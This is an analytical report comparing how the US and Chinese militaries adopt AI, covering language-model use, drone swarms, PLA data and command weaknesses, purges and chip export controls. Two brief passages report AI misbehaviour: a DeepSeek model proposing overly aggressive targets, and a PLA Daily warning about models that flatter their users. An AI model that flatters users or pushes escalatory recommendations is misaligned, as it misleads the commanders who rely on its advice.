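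Much of the use of GenAI.mil is light. In a June notice, the Department of War reported 1.6 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts over the first six months. Even 99 million prompts would be only about 60 per person. Most of the work seems to be clerical. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), the portal is meant to reduce "drudge work", and the article's photograph shows a contracting officer using it to streamline contract support. Mazol said frontier models would spread from the unclassified network to the secret and top-secret ones. GenAI.mil is clearly in regular service, but as office software. The evidence that the US military uses language models in war rests on Claude's role in Maven, and exactly what that role was is unclear.

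The evidence on the Chinese side comes mainly from tenders. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. A Reuters review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, carried by The Jerusalem Post, found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model.

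Some of the requests are for work similar to that done on GenAI.mil. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and answer questions, as well as analyse flight paths and compare images. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe other requests as plainly for fighting. One was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, another for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack", and a third for a model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

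It is unknown how many of these systems exist. Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built, and McFaul and Bresnick say the documents don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says only that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. Cheung and Lau report that some pilots are under way but call adoption "nascent". They also found PLA experts reporting that one DeepSeek model sometimes proposed overly aggressive target assignments and that some evaluations used samples too small to trust.

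The tenders could understate Chinese use. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers, so a unit with a capable server and a few engineers could start without a public notice. Even so, a dozen tenders, or several dozen, suggest much less use than the Pentagon's half a million daily users. The PLA appears to be buying language models and running a few trials, while the Pentagon has them in regular service. The American lead is large in office work but harder to measure in combat, where the public record contains one American example and no Chinese one.

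### Replicator and what followed it

The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025 and counter China's advantage in numbers. The Congressional Research Service found that only "hundreds" had arrived by then, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. Some of the systems were unreliable, some were too slow or expensive to build in quantity, and some were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them.

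Software was the harder problem for Replicator. Its drones came from many manufacturers, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different types and attack with them as a swarm, in which drones coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot. The Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, with a deadline in 2027.

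Other American programmes have had mixed results. A prototype fighter drone for the Air Force flew in August 2025, and the service plans to buy 1,000 or more, according to Asia Times. Jay Stout, a critic it cites, warns that such aircraft may end up costing nearly as much as crewed jets. The Navy received an extra $5 billion for maritime drones, but in tests one of its drone boats collided with another after a software failure. The Pentagon also paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with the supplier L3Harris.

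### Chinese swarms and combat drones

In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier directing 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. The National University of Defence Technology, a PLA institution, developed the software, and one of its researchers said the drones could plan their own routes while being jammed. DroneXL pointed out that the soldier's role in such a system is to set goals and watch a screen while algorithms fly the drones. That would be real autonomy if it works as described, but the test almost certainly took place in clear weather, over known ground and without enemy fire.

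A second system, Atlas, appeared on state television in March. It consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Its maker, the state conglomerate CETC, says one person can control 96 of its drones. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes Atlas engineers as saying the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal".

One of CETC's own institutes gave a more modest assessment of Chinese drone swarms in September 2026, which Liang summarised in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026). The institute considers swarms of identical drones mature, but not swarms of mixed types or coordination between air, land and sea. It says drones still have trouble detecting small targets against cluttered backgrounds, and it criticises duplicated projects and too much attention to hype. These admissions are better evidence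 than the television footage because they come from a manufacturer and appeared in a state newspaper.

Both countries seem to be stuck on the problem of getting drones from different makers to work together. Replicator ran into trouble because it tried to combine many makers' drones, and China's demonstrations avoided this problem by using drones from a single developer. The Chinese swarms are further along than anything the US has shown in public, but they are at best still in trials. No public evidence shows an ordinary PLA unit equipped with either swarm.

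China's large stealth drones are much less autonomous than the swarms. In November state media reported that the GJ-11, an Air Force drone of more than ten tonnes, had hit its target in its first live-fire strike mission. Two human operators carried out the strike, so it demonstrates remote control. An expert in Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) said the aircraft had "likely" reached combat capability, which suggests that squadrons may not yet be flying it routinely. Newdick's *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (2026) reports that Chinese media also say it can work alongside crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters.

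Its naval relative, the GJ-21, made its first takeoff and landing aboard the amphibious assault ship Sichuan in October. A navy source told the state news agency Xinhua that this gave the navy the ability to operate such drones at sea, according to People's Daily Online's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff* (2026). MarineLink's *Chinese Stealth Drone Successfully Takes Off, Lands on Amphibious Assault Ship* (2026) more accurately called it a trial, since this was a first landing. Automated systems help the drone land on a moving deck, but that doesn't mean it can choose what to attack. The US Navy landed an experimental stealth drone, the X-47B, on a carrier in 2013 and never put it into service.

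Simpler drones are in regular Chinese service. The PLA used to hold one-off drone warfare exercises but has now made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements, according to Asia Society (2026). Units still have problems with the equipment. Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* reports that in April PLA Daily praised a deputy brigade commander who stayed late to sort out coordination between crewed and uncrewed mine-clearing machines. These reports show that units use unmanned equipment but give little indication of how much AI is in it.

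### Does the United States trail in drones?

Several writers in 2026 thought China was ahead in drones, at least in part. DroneXL said China had demonstrated coordination on a scale that American systems had not publicly matched. Hosford judged China far ahead of the rest of the world in making batteries, which power most small drones, and saw its civilian drone industry as a source of military technology. He gives no production totals for either military, but trade gives a rough idea of capacity. According to a Newsweek report cited by Asia Times, Ukraine was buying tens of thousands of cheap Chinese drones a month in 2024, while the US Replicator program delivered hundreds in two years. Replicator's weapons were bigger and more complex, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

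Defenders of the American approach answer that tests are meant to find faults. DroneXL itself accepts that a fleet from many makers is harder to build but may be more resilient, because a flaw in one maker's software would not disable the whole fleet. China has also had to study drone warfare from outside. Its effort to learn from the war in Ukraine is the most systematic of any power not fighting there, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026).

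An older objection is that counting small drones is a poor way to compare the two militaries. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2023 that trying to match China's numbers was a mistake. In March 2024 Sam Tangredi argued that small drones lack the range and explosive power for a Pacific war, and that the US should buy long-range anti-ship missiles, sea mines and torpedoes instead.

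Tangredi's argument also implies that China's advantage would be less useful in an invasion of Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, too far for the small battery-powered quadcopters that Chinese factories make in the greatest numbers. These quadcopters would matter most after Chinese troops had landed, or if ships carried the drones close to shore. The PLA would need larger drones such as the GJ-11 for the crossing, and nobody outside China knows how many of those it has.

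## What limits the PLA: data, officers, command and chips

Chinese officers and engineers often write that missing data, weak commanders, slow chains of approval and inferior hardware make it hard for the Chinese military (PLA) to adopt AI. The US military has similar problems, so these weaknesses affect the comparison only where they are worse in the PLA.

### Training data without a war

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and records of that war would be nearly useless for training a model today. The PLA lacks data from a recent war, such as sensor recordings of targets that hide and shoot back, or logs of what commanders knew when they made a decision.

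CSET documented this worry in its 2024 study of Chinese journal articles. Its researcher read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, defence companies and institutes 16, and academics at other universities 12. Several authors wrote that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Others called simulations slow and expensive. Some doubted that even a real war would help much, because the data must be labelled correctly and enemy decoys make that difficult. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data is still on paper and seldom gets digitized.

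Simulation and exercises can substitute for combat data better in some tasks than in others. Software that hunts submarines needs data on the sea's normal sounds, which the PLA can record in peacetime. Probasco and colleagues found requests for projects to map underwater noise, salinity and temperature, and to learn routine shipping patterns so that unusual movements stand out. A simulator can also produce plausible radar echoes, because the physics is well understood. But a programmer has to guess how an enemy would make decisions, and the model then learns to beat that guess. The lack of a recent war should therefore matter least for finding ships and most for advising a commander on what the other side will do next.

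Data also has to reach the software, and Chinese authors described information stuck on the platform that collected it and links too slow to carry drone video. To ease the data shortage, they proposed measures including artificial data, partnerships with commercial firms, and methods that learn from small samples.

The US military has far more recent combat data, including from the 13,000 targets it struck in Iran. But it has not fought a large modern navy since 1945, so it too would have to guess how a war with China would unfold. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of Pentagon networks, said that decades of delayed maintenance had left them in "potential peril" for the AI age, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). The PLA has not fought a major war for 47 years, but the American advantage in data is probably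 smaller for a Pacific war than that suggests.

### What the PLA's silence can prove

The Chinese articles in CSET's study mostly predate ChatGPT. A more recent RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. It found that data was still a problem, especially under water and in complex air combat. PLA writers also worried about models that invent facts and about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software has selected.

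The reviewers found concrete accounts of army, navy and air force units using AI to run warehouses, and many reports about education and simulated training. But they found "only conceptual discussions" of using AI to speed up combat decisions or get groups of machines to cooperate, with no evidence of concrete applications or publicized results for either.

Silence of this kind is evidence that the systems don't exist only to the extent that the PLA would have mentioned them if they did. Suppose, for illustration, that a PLA with such systems in service would keep quiet about them 80 per cent of the time, and that a PLA without them would always have nothing to say. A reader who started at even odds should then raise the chance that the systems don't exist to only about 56 per cent, even after a review of 100 articles.

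The PLA has obvious reasons to talk about using AI in warehouses but not in targeting. Wang and colleagues observe that Chinese media rarely cover AI in weapons in as much depth as AI in logistics. They could also read only the abstracts in many of the journals. The televised trial of 200 drones under one soldier's control, six months after their review period ended, went beyond conceptual discussion.

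The finding is more useful against the claim that AI already runs the PLA's kill chains, because 19 months of the PLA's own publications did not provide evidence for that claim.

### The "five incapables"

The PLA has an unflattering slogan for the failings of its own officers, the "five incapables". As Wang and colleagues explain it, officers often struggle to:

1. judge a situation independently
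2. understand what their superiors intend
3. make operational decisions of their own
4. deploy their forces
5. deal with the unexpected.

A decision support system looks like a remedy for most of these problems. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees such systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists at the top, Party leaders could also turn to AI-enabled command to bypass officers whose loyalty they doubt.

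An officer who can't judge a situation will also struggle to judge what the software recommends, and PLA writers know this. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that users must ask the right questions and understand a model's limits, because a model can't take responsibility for what follows. Other writers want standard courses, a library of worked examples, or temporary postings to big civilian construction projects where PLA personnel could practise working with AI. In June 2025 the PLA announced a new university under its Information Support Force, the branch that runs its networks, with majors that include big data and "intelligent vision", but its graduates will take years to reach senior command.

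American commanders have an advantage because they have used Maven in a war. But the strike on the school in Minab shows that experienced people with good software can still approve a terrible target.

### The purges and the reports that feed the machines

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The commission is the Party body that commands the PLA. Zhang and Liu were its last leaders with substantial operational experience, according to Lim (2026) in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed alongside himself in 2022 were now gone. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. By August 2026, barely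 a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts were permanently filled, by one estimate.

Removing senior officers deprives the PLA of experience. Lim argues that it also gives the officers who remain a reason to report that everything is going well. Their reports on readiness, supplies and training become data for decision support systems, whose output is then false but looks precise. On Lim's account, a leader who uses these systems ends up relying on false reports from the officers he distrusted.

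Lim says the argument applies only to some kinds of AI. A model that recognises ships in satellite images does not depend on readiness reports. The systems at risk are those meant to help or replace weak commanders, which may be the ones Xi wants most.

There is some evidence that units file false reports. In late 2025 the commission's new disciplinary rules told units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results, which suggests that some had been doing so. No public evidence shows that false reports have harmed a particular Chinese AI system. Lim searched about 57,000 articles in PLA Daily and found many on bad training data and many on false reporting, but none that connected purges, false reporting and military AI. Censorship and ignorance would explain that gap equally well, and Lim does not claim to know which is responsible.

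### Counting promises that the commander decides

The same collection of articles is the source of Lim's count of how often PLA Daily affirmed the human commander's final authority over AI. The rise looks dramatic, but the newspaper was also writing much more about AI:

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
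| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirming articles as a share of the total | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

So the share rose by about 1.4 percentage points, and even that may overstate the change in emphasis. The number of articles linking AI specifically to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the affirming share of those articles rose by only about an eighth. Most of the increase comes from the newspaper's growing interest in the subject.

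Lim's method also counts a passing mention as much as a whole essay, because the program searched for combinations of Chinese keywords, such as phrases for "the commander decides", and nobody classified the articles by hand. PLA Daily prints what the commission allows, so the count measures an official position rather than what officers believe or what happens in a headquarters.

For eight years, the PLA has officially rejected replacing commanders with software, even while buying more AI. Official positions can change quickly in China, but even if Xi wanted to make this change, officers who have read for years that they must decide may be slow to accept a machine's decision.

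### Fast decisions under Party control

AI saves little time if a unit must wait for permission to act on its output. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily has run at least four articles since July 2026 on giving frontline commanders more freedom. One, from October, complained that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they sought approval "level by level". It proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. In November two Air Force researchers praised Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which lets a unit strike a target in its assigned area without further approval if its superiors have already delegated the authority.

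The October article also states that larger operations must stay under central command. Within a unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. None of the reforms in these articles would remove the committee's oversight or the commissar's role.

AI might let the PLA have both speed and central control. Wang and colleagues quote two officers of an air defence brigade who imagine a system that publishes a live list of targets and assigns each one to the best available weapon. Junior officers would have little to decide. This could work very well in an exercise, but in a war it would depend on communications that the enemy was jamming, and a brigade that had never practised deciding for itself would be in trouble once the list stopped arriving. Delegation works better when communications fail, because a unit that already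 has the authority to fire can carry on without its headquarters.

The US military teaches delegation as doctrine, which should help it here, but it has not solved the problem of software for small units. DroneXL reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the Senate the Army could not match Delta. Maven's best-documented successes also came in a campaign run by large headquarters with working communications.

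### How far to believe the complaints

PLA writers routinely criticize their own military, and slogans like the "five incapables" are partly meant to make officers study harder. Criticism can also be a way to ask for money. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote one of the bleakest articles in CSET's collection, on the poor quality of Chinese sensors, and went on to call for an industrial policy to fund companies like those he represents.

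CSET's method probably makes the PLA's problems look somewhat worse than they are. The 59 articles were the ones that discussed obstacles, so they can't show the views in the other 71. CSET also treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA needed to improve in it, because open criticism can damage a career. That is sensible, but it counts some ordinary research proposals as admissions of weakness. Most of the 59 articles' authors believed the United States was ahead, while American officials were warning that China was, and both groups wanted their governments to do more.

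The complaints may also understate the problems, because censors can remove an article and authors can decide not to write one. A complaint is most credible when it is specific and gains its author nothing. In *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, Liu reports a PLA Daily warning about models that flatter their users, but any armed force could have issued it. The admission that Dalian kept paper records in filing cabinets is stronger evidence, because it would not help anyone win a large research budget, but it is at least four years old.

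### Do chip controls slow the PLA?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI. Purchase requests offer some evidence that the restrictions hurt the PLA. Probasco and colleagues found that PLA buyers had requested advanced US-designed chips, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded that they wanted Nvidia's because Chinese ones fell short. PLA units also use language models that Chinese civilian companies trained on American hardware, so chip sales to civilian laboratories can indirectly help the military.

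The argument that export controls matter little rests on the small size of most known PLA projects. The AI contracts with listed prices in CSET's 2020 sample averaged $240,000, which would buy about eight top Nvidia chips at around $30,000 each. Recognising ships or translating documents doesn't take a giant data centre. If Chinese chips are slower, the state can give the military priority access to the best of them. Units can also download strong Chinese models for free, and export rules can't remove a model that is already on a PLA server.

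Smuggling weakens the controls further. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. One per cent of them would supply much of the computing power needed for projects of the size the PLA advertises. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

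The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- **Renting chips abroad.** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
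- **Five more countries.** Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that already provide this much power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- **The old plan.** The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

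The PLA is unlikely to run secret work in a rented Malaysian data centre, so the rule will affect it mainly through the civilian companies whose models it uses. But the US also allows some chip sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

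Chips probably limit the PLA less today than data or officers do. Scharre put Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, and a delay of months matters little to a military that takes years to retrain its commanders. This could change if armies begin to run thousands of AI agents at once, because computing power would then limit how much work the agents could do, however good the model was.

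### The Pentagon's own shortage

The Pentagon can buy the chips but has too few secure places to put them. Harper reports that James Mazol, the research official who called computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, wants data centres that the government owns and contractors operate. He also wants computing power in the regions where the US expects to fight, and containers of computing equipment near the front, where links to distant data centres might fail.

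The Pentagon plans to pay for this through a programme called AI Arsenal. It wants to spend $29.5 billion on the programme in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives $46 billion, apparently because that figure covers several years. Congress was still considering the request in September 2026. Even if Congress approves it, the Pentagon will have to build and secure the sites before it can train a model on its classified data there.
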